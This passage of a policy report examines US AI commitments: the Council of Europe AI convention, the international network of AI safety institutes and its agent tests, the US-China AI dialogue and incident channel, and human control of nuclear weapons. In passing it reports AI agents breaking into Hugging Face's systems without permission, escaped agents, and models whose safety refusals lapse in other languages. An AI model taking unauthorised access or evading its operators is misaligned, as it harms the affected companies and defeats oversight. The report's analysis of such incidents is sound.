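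These duties cover public bodies and companies acting for them, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua explained in *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine that it will use other measures. The European Union will rely on its own AI Act. The United States has not declared which option it will take.

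States need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It therefore has little bearing on the dangers that Washington now discusses with Beijing. It mainly covers how governments treat people when they use AI, for example in deciding who receives a benefit.

### Why the signature does not bind Washington

The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, together with Britain, the European Union and seven other states. Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, hoped the signatures would be "followed quickly by ratifications", as quoted in JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

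A state that signs such a treaty expresses support for it, but takes on its duties only by ratifying it. A US president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Biden left office four months after the United States signed, and Trump has shown no interest in ratifying.

Other governments have also been slow to ratify the convention. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the European Union had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union is not a member, so the convention still needs four more, at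 least three of them from members. It cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it will not do so in 2026.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification takes parliamentary votes, legal reviews and sometimes new laws. Ratification would also create a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of member governments that could interpret the convention and gradually build shared expectations of how to apply it. The conference could not punish anyone, but the Trump administration has objected to UN bodies with even less authority.

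The United States has not ratified the treaty, but neither have Britain, Norway or Japan, so this is weak evidence of a change in policy. The shift in Washington did not stop other states from signing. Ten have signed since Trump's return, including Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit.

### The duties of a signatory, and how to end them

Signing a treaty has one legal effect before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

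The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. The State Department still regards many of its rules as customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. American officials appear to take Article 18 seriously, because two administrations have ended the duty in writing.

The first case was the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Bill Clinton's administration signed it on 31 December 2000, the last possible day. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state under George W. Bush, informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. Washington then persuaded dozens of countries to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. That campaign would have been hard to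 reconcile with a duty not to defeat the statute's purpose.

Trump followed the same procedure in his first term. In September 2013, Barack Obama's secretary of state, John Kerry, had signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Trump told a National Rifle Association meeting in April 2019 that he would withdraw the signature, and in July his administration sent the UN a notice worded much like Bolton's. The press calls this "unsigning", though the UN's treaty records still show the American signatures on both treaties, with the notices beside them.

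The Dutch government's treaty database shows no such notice for the AI convention. The Council of Europe keeps the official record, and a notice sent after late October 2026 might appear only there. If the Council has received no notice, the American signature still stands, but Washington has not acted on it. We can infer little about the administration's opinion of the convention from the lack of a notice, because a treaty that is not in force places no burden on Washington, and no domestic lobby has fought this one as gun owners fought the Arms Trade Treaty.

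Kratsios's speech in New Delhi rejecting global governance looks like a poor substitute for a letter making Washington's intention clear. Article 18 prescribes no form, so a lawyer might cite the speech, but Kratsios did not mention the convention, which leaves each state to regulate AI at home. The State Department has also twice sent written notices naming the treaty concerned.

The remaining duty is light. A signatory would defeat a treaty's purpose by making it pointless for the others to carry it out, for example by destroying a building it had promised to hand over. An equivalent is hard to think of for a convention on human rights. Neither revoking Biden's order on AI nor arguing abroad against European rules comes close. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. Governments gain the reputation of having signed a binding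 treaty but for now have to change very little.

### The network's founding promises

The network began with a much looser document. On 21 November 2024 the AI safety institutes and equivalent offices of nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and issued a mission statement. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) affirmed the statement of intent on safety science from the Seoul summit in May. The members called themselves technical organisations and set out four areas of work:

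- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint exercises
- shared ways of interpreting test results
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by sharing information and tools

Each of the four items begins with "We plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members created no voting rules, budget or exit procedure. On paper, these commitments are no firmer than the Bletchley Declaration, but the people who made them would do the work themselves and had already started.

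### Three joint tests

The network's members have published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls shared evaluations, recorded each institute's role in the three and found no later exercise.

| Published | Subject | Led by | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Co-led |
| February 2025 | Safety in many languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom (languages) | Sources differ |
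| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan | Absent |

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in another language, and an institute that tests only in English would miss this. The participants wanted a shared testing method that works across languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, not including the United States, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* lists only the third exercise as having no American participation. Both may be right if the American institute joined only the cybersecurity work, which the Australian summary does not cover.

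In the third exercise, the members turned to agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led one on cybersecurity. For the first strand, testers ran two models as agents in nine languages and had two other models judge their behaviour. People then reviewed the agents' behaviour, with access to the judge models' ratings. This let the testers check the judge models as well as the agents, although reviewers who can see a model's rating may lean towards it. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that three members, including the Commission's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity evaluations.

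Anyone looking for a verdict on the models' safety will be disappointed. As *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains, testing agents was so new that the participants cared more about problems of method than about the scores. Their report lists every member of the network except the United States, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025.)

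The Americans remained in the network, however. According to the Australian Department of Industry, they attended the July 2025 directors' meeting in Vancouver where members presented the results. Lutnick had renamed their institute CAISI only the month before, and the turmoil of that spring could explain their absence from the test just as well as a decision of principle could.

### The network without the word "safety"

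CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego in December 2025. There the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of name to the network's "evolving priorities" and does not identify who proposed it. American preferences probably played a part, but Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name before the Americans did, so Washington may not have had to push.

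CAISI's own account of the network is the clearest evidence of continuity. In February 2026 the members published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which CAISI announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In the announcement, CAISI credits itself with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before it had that name. The Trump administration thus claimed a Biden-era project as its own achievement, which it has not done with Bletchley or the UN resolution that Washington drafted.

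But it gave the project new aims. According to the same announcement, CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The founders had written about reducing harm and making sure that AI "benefits all of humanity". Chinese diplomats would notice this change, even if technicians comparing test methods might not.

American methods have since entered the network's shared guidance. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first document on best practice, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names a NIST publication, AI 800-2, as the main work the guidance builds on. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes also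 published essays on open questions, but no American essay appears with them. The members plan to work next on agents, which were also the subject of the test the Americans missed.

CAISI also works with individual members of the network. That month, it and its British counterpart tested the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The project was bilateral, but the two institutes had led the network's pilot together in 2024 and were still testing models together under a different American president.

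The American position has been less certain since September. Trump's order on "super intelligence" directs federal agencies not to acknowledge the term "AI" where the law allows, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The network still has "AI" in its name. By late November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks are nearly unchanged, and they include "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The British listed the United States as a member of the network in July, but in mid-November only one summary in NIST's list of AI news, from February, named the network.

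### Legal form against shared work

The network has clearly lasted better than the treaty signature, which is among the texts left unused. Under Trump, American officials hosted one of the network's meetings, contributed to its guidance and publicly took credit for it. That comes close to restating the commitment in a narrower form. The promise on joint testing is the exception, since Americans are missing from the latest exercise and possibly from part of the one before it.

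Staff and joint projects are not enough to keep a commitment alive. The International AI Safety Report had a secretariat and regular work, but Washington declined to back its 2026 edition. The American declaration on military AI had working groups, which stopped when the administration changed. The network differed from both because it suited CAISI, an agency the administration wanted to keep. CAISI had orders to develop testing methods and spread American standards, and the network offered it nine partners willing to discuss both. The network also had no members that Washington regards as adversaries, so the main American complaint about the UN did not apply to it.

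The convention had no such agency behind it, and without ratification its status as a treaty could not make up for that. A treaty does have one practical advantage over a declaration or a network, because a president who wants to end the duty created by signing has an established way to do so, and the notice goes on a public record. If CAISI stopped sending people to the network's meetings, outsiders might need a year to be sure it had withdrawn.

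## The bilateral AI talks: Geneva in 2024, restarted in 2026

On 14 May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for talks on AI alone, without the other governments that take part in the AI summits and UN debates. The meeting set a precedent for such talks, but it produced no joint text and so left later negotiators no agreed language. In 2026 the Trump administration opened its own talks with Beijing on much the same subject. The two governments' statements leave unclear whether these talks revived Biden's initiative or replaced it with a new one.

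### The meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. They wanted officials to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems and possible areas of cooperation, according to CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, which introduces a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first meeting took place six months later.

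Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both specialists in technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Beijing also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, but its choice of leader suggests that it treated the talks mainly as part of its relations with Washington.

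Each government then issued its own readout. The White House focused on risk. It said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety, that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and that Washington wanted to keep lines of communication open. Beijing also reported an exchange on AI's risks but gave more attention to global governance, offering to work with other countries, including the United States, on a worldwide framework and standards for AI. It also objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relayed Chinese state radio's account.

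Washington objected to how China was using AI, while Beijing objected to US restrictions on what China could buy. Probably neither delegation had the authority to resolve the other's complaint.

### Why no second round followed

China had called Geneva the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, so it evidently expected more meetings. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing for talks with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. China reported afterwards that the two governments meant to hold a second round at a suitable time, but none is known to have taken place under Biden.

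Neither government has publicly explained why the talks stopped after Geneva. The American election in November probably made Beijing reluctant to negotiate with a departing administration, and the dispute over chips left it with little to gain from another meeting. The two governments may also have focused on the nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima that month. These explanations are guesses, but all of them concern events before Trump returned to office.

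The gap between Geneva and the next official talks lasted 28 months, and Biden was in office for the first eight. The Trump administration therefore inherited stalled talks rather than breaking off active ones, and it did not restart them for well over a year.

Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) helps run a series of dialogues between Chinese and American experts, many of them former officials. The thirteenth round, held in Dubai in November 2025, had more than 30 participants, including Colin Kahl, a former Biden Pentagon official. They worked through specific scenarios, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Such meetings don't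 commit either government to anything, but they gave officials in both capitals people to consult who had already compared the two sides' terms.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports both statements and links the American concern to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release for fear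 that hackers would exploit it.

Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Misuse was also a convenient place to start, since a government can discuss what criminals might do with AI without admitting that its own companies or armed forces pose any danger. But the subject was narrower than the one in Geneva, and keeping models away from criminals does not help if a model acts against its lawful operator's wishes.

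US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported after the first day that the talks had included AI. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported Bessent's description of the meeting as "very successful".

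The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had ruled out discussing controls on chip exports, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If so, the two sides kept Beijing's main grievance from Geneva off the agenda. On 12 November an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily still accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

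### Two accounts of the same agreement

Trump received Xi in Washington immediately after the trade talks. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published a list of eight points on 26 September. China's commerce ministry explained the trade talks separately in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry | Chinese commerce ministry |
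|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue | AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | November 2026 | Before the end of November 2026 |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Channel for AI-related incidents | Channel for AI incidents |

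The two governments' accounts agree on everything of substance, unlike the readouts from Geneva. Both announced a dialogue on the same subject, a date for the next meeting and a channel for incidents. An official can compare the two accounts to show that both governments accepted the same thing in September 2026.

Washington and Beijing use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's ministries kept the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and Guo was still using it on 28 September. The difference is harmless while each side writes its own summary, but it would become a practical problem in a joint text because Trump has since ordered American officials to stop writing "AI" wherever the law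 allows.

Beijing also gave AI modest prominence. It was seventh of the foreign ministry's eight points and seventh of the ten headings in the commerce ministry's explanation, two places below a working group on agriculture.

Officials on both sides quickly distinguished the dialogue from global AI governance, though for different reasons. Kratsios wrote on X that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. In Beijing, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was giving up its broad approach to AI governance for the narrower American one. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep in touch with Washington through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI and other channels, as Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reported.

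### The first dialogue or the second

On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, announced that Bessent and He Lifeng had held the "first dialogue" on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the spokesman placed the dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was the first under that mechanism, though the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The headline of the state broadcaster's report, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), did not mention the mechanism.

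The foreign ministry, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, used different language. The "intergovernmental dialogue" Guo mentioned is Beijing's name for the Geneva talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May only that the leaders had agreed to "hold" one, but a week later the organisers of a discussion at Tsinghua wrote that the leaders had agreed to "resume" it (CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026)). Tsinghua's experts often advise the government but do not speak for it.

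The White House wrote in September that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, and Bessent later called it new. In a Chinese translation of his November speech, he announces a "new round" of dialogue, which would imply an earlier one (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). The translation comes from a Russian state agency, so it is weak evidence.

No official of either government named Geneva as the origin of the talks in these statements. Washington has an obvious political reason to leave it out, since the meeting took place under Biden. Beijing may have left it out because its commerce ministry was reporting on its own negotiations and had not helped lead the earlier ones.

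The 2026 talks can be seen as a continuation of the 2024 Geneva talks because both were bilateral, concerned the risks of advanced AI, and followed a personal agreement between the two presidents. But they differ in nearly every other way. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, while the Treasury Secretary and a vice premier run the 2026 talks as part of trade negotiations. The 2026 talks also have a different English name, cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks, and include a practical task that Geneva never had, the incident channel.

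The 2026 dialogue therefore replaces the Geneva talks, though it takes up the same subject. He Lifeng and Bessent are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and can settle more on the spot. But they have tied AI to a trade truce, which they extended in September only to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too, whatever either side thinks about the risks of AI.

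### Bessent's speech and the round planned for November

On 10 November, a week before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose, speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

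The American-led UN resolution of 2024 is a precedent for the first idea, and the Bletchley Declaration is a looser precedent for the second. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. According to Reuters's report of the speech, he cited none of these texts and announced no commitment, saying only that he "expected" an exchange of practices. Still, a member of Trump's cabinet had put two of the Biden administration's main concerns on the agenda with Beijing, in words that Biden's officials could have used.

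China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation in trade, science and culture. Phoenix Television's report on the evening, *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), includes no remarks from him on testing models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The dialogue had not yet taken place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) wrote that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had proposed.

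The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had been preparing the agenda and participant list online and in person (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unconfirmed whether the round took place, and no outcome is known. Officials may have met without publishing anything, postponed the meeting, or decided that the exchange in Shenzhen was enough to meet the November deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce a result.

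### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the only concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build, and they have published almost nothing about how it will work. The White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet, and Berkowitz noted that it is also unclear what a warning would contain. By mid-November no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither side has announced a duty to notify the other, and Bessent spoke only of a channel through which the two could warn each other.

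American analysts interviewed by the broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident touched nuclear command systems.

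The choice of threshold would determine whether one government had to tell the other about incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Triolo's test would have required Washington to tell Beijing, because the agents entered an American company's systems without permission. Chan's test probably would not have, since the break-in shut down nothing comparable to a hospital. The American proposal of September refers to threats to national security, so the answer would depend on who judges what counts as one. Huxiu identified this as the main open dispute and suggested that Beijing does not want Washington to define the term alone.

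The same commentary describes a case that fits none of these thresholds well. According to its summary of a CNN investigation published on 18 September, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst found the mistake. The commentator argues that this near miss led to the incident channel, but his only evidence is that the trade talks opened two days after CNN's story. Neither government has linked the two. The incident came closer to an armed clash than anything at Hugging Face, although it involved no attack and no escaped agent.

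Even an agreed threshold would not be enough. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. Each would probably also need technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions, which in the United States would presumably mean CAISI.

### How much to expect

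Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He believed that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to think it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He acknowledged that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA.

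Triolo and Chan, who start from the narrower question of whether the two governments can warn each other of accidents, are more hopeful. A hotline does not require either side to slow down or share technology, and Triolo thought the channel could stay useful even when tension is high. The two governments met once in Geneva and then not again for more than two years, which supports McGuire on the wider agenda. This history is weaker evidence about the channel, because nobody tried to build one in 2024.

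The two views come closest on secrecy. Triolo argued that the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information, which may be harder than choosing a threshold. A government that reports an escaped agent also shows its rival what its laboratories can build and where their safeguards failed. A useful warning would therefore require some disclosure, but Trump told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, CBS News reported.

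## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Trump returned to office, Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons. It is one short sentence, which each government published in its own account of the meeting. It did not require either government to tell the other anything about its laboratories, whereas an incident channel can work only if both do. Trump's officials have since repeated the idea of human control more than once, without mentioning Lima.

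### One sentence in two readouts

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same English wording except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the two delegations almost certainly agreed on the wording before the presidents met.

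The sentence does not mention AI, and only its place in the readouts connects it to the subject. In the American readout, it comes between a sentence on the need to address the risks of AI systems and one on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing also put it in a passage on AI, but left both neighbouring sentences out of its first readout. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added them about three and a half hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). An American official who wants to remind Beijing of the wider points on AI risk should therefore cite that overview.

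China had been slow to accept the principle that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A US commission on AI and national security recommended in January 2021 that the main nuclear powers affirm it, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a joint paper in August 2022. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, then publicly invited China and Russia to follow, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) described months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. Two months before Lima, China had also declined to endorse the REAIM text, which included a clause on the same point.

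After the meeting, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the agreement to reporters as a basic principle on which the two governments could build (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field, though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He would not predict further steps, and when a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, he said he had no assurances.

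Sullivan called the agreement nuclear risk reduction, which he distinguished from arms control, where countries negotiate how many weapons they have and where they deploy them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* gives examples of risk reduction such as crisis hotlines and advance notices of missile launches. A government can tell whether its rival sends those notices, but it has no comparable way to observe how the rival would decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and Biden and Xi announced no way to check.

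They also left "human control" undefined. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has treated a person as "in the loop" when a weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the system can begin one without that person's approval. The Lima wording does not clearly exclude the looser arrangement, since an officer who can stop an attack has some control over it.

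The word "decision" leaves a wider gap, because Biden and Xi did not mention the information on which a leader acts. In their 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France had promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, developers have little data for training and testing models in this field, and officers under pressure may trust a model's advice too much because it looks objective.

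### American policy without Lima

Five weeks after Lima, the United States put its own version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law on military policy, makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the long-standing rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The provision addresses the step after the president's decision.

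The provision is a statement of policy with a soft "should", but it is more secure than the Lima understanding in two respects. Only Congress can repeal a statute, so Trump cannot cancel it by memorandum, as he did the tax commitment, and it applies whatever China does. It is unconfirmed whether Congress repeated or changed the provision in the defence act for 2026.

The Trump administration made its own commitment in May 2026, in a report for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden Pentagon's formal statement of American nuclear policy, even though the administration generally preferred the 2018 review from Trump's first term. Air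 & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that two months before the NPT report, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he planned no new review and thought the 2018 one "very good".

| Text | Who made the commitment | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
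| Lima, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act for 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decisions |
| NPT report, May 2026 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |

American policy under Trump is somewhat broader than what Biden agreed with Xi, because it also covers the information that reaches the president. It would probably have stayed much the same if the Lima meeting had never taken place. An American negotiator can still cite the Lima sentence to Beijing without going beyond US policy, since Washington has promised everything in it on its own.

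### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In the autumn of 2025, Mexico brought a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command systems to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear powers to publish doctrines under which such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

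The preamble notes China and the United States' affirmation of 16 November 2024, quotes its words on human control and calls for "other similar explicit declarations". It is the closest thing to a single written record of the Lima sentence. According to RSIS, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States voted against, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained, along with India and Pakistan.

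Washington's explanation of its vote suggests that it still supported the Lima statement, though a critic could call the vote a contradiction because it opposed a demand for what Biden had affirmed. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the draft did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. In the next sentence they repeated their 2022 commitment almost word for word. They did not object to the paragraph about Lima. Three days later the American delegate referred the committee to this statement as an account of her own government's position, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

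The complaint about benefits is a weak reason for rejecting a resolution on risk. RSIS more convincingly suggests that the nuclear powers did not want the Assembly to create expectations about how they run their forces. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". India said that humans would make its decisions on nuclear use, but it abstained, partly because it thought AI might improve nuclear command systems. According to RSIS, China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers.

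Britain and France voted the same way as the United States without any comparable change in AI policy, so the vote is poor evidence of what Trump changed. The American switch from support to opposition on the more general resolution about military AI is better evidence, because Britain and France did not follow. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists neither among the five states that voted against it in 2025. The nuclear question was on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026, but if it came to a vote again, how Washington and Beijing voted is unconfirmed.

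### A proposal for the May summit

On 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed that the two presidents reaffirm the 2024 statement and perhaps go further. AI looked like a more promising subject than the size of China's arsenal, which China had already refused to discuss. The commentary suggested that each side describe how it thought particular AI systems could lead to nuclear escalation, and let the other correct its assumptions. It also proposed that the two governments add AI emergencies to their crisis exercises and explore an "AI hotline", which the American summit team had reportedly raised too.

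The presidents agreed at that summit to hold a dialogue on AI, but they are not known to have reaffirmed the statement. The incident channel they announced in September resembles the proposed hotline, but nobody has explained whether it would cover nuclear command systems.

Chatham House had hoped that a reaffirmation would also help the NPT review conference, then meeting in New York. The conference ended without consensus, according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026). In July the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

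The administration may have avoided the 2024 statement because Biden had made it, and may also have thought another affirmation was worth little. In November 2025 the American delegate told the UN committee that "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" was not holding up nuclear disarmament. She blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control and accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War. On that view, affirming human control would let China appear cooperative without discussing its warheads.

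### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

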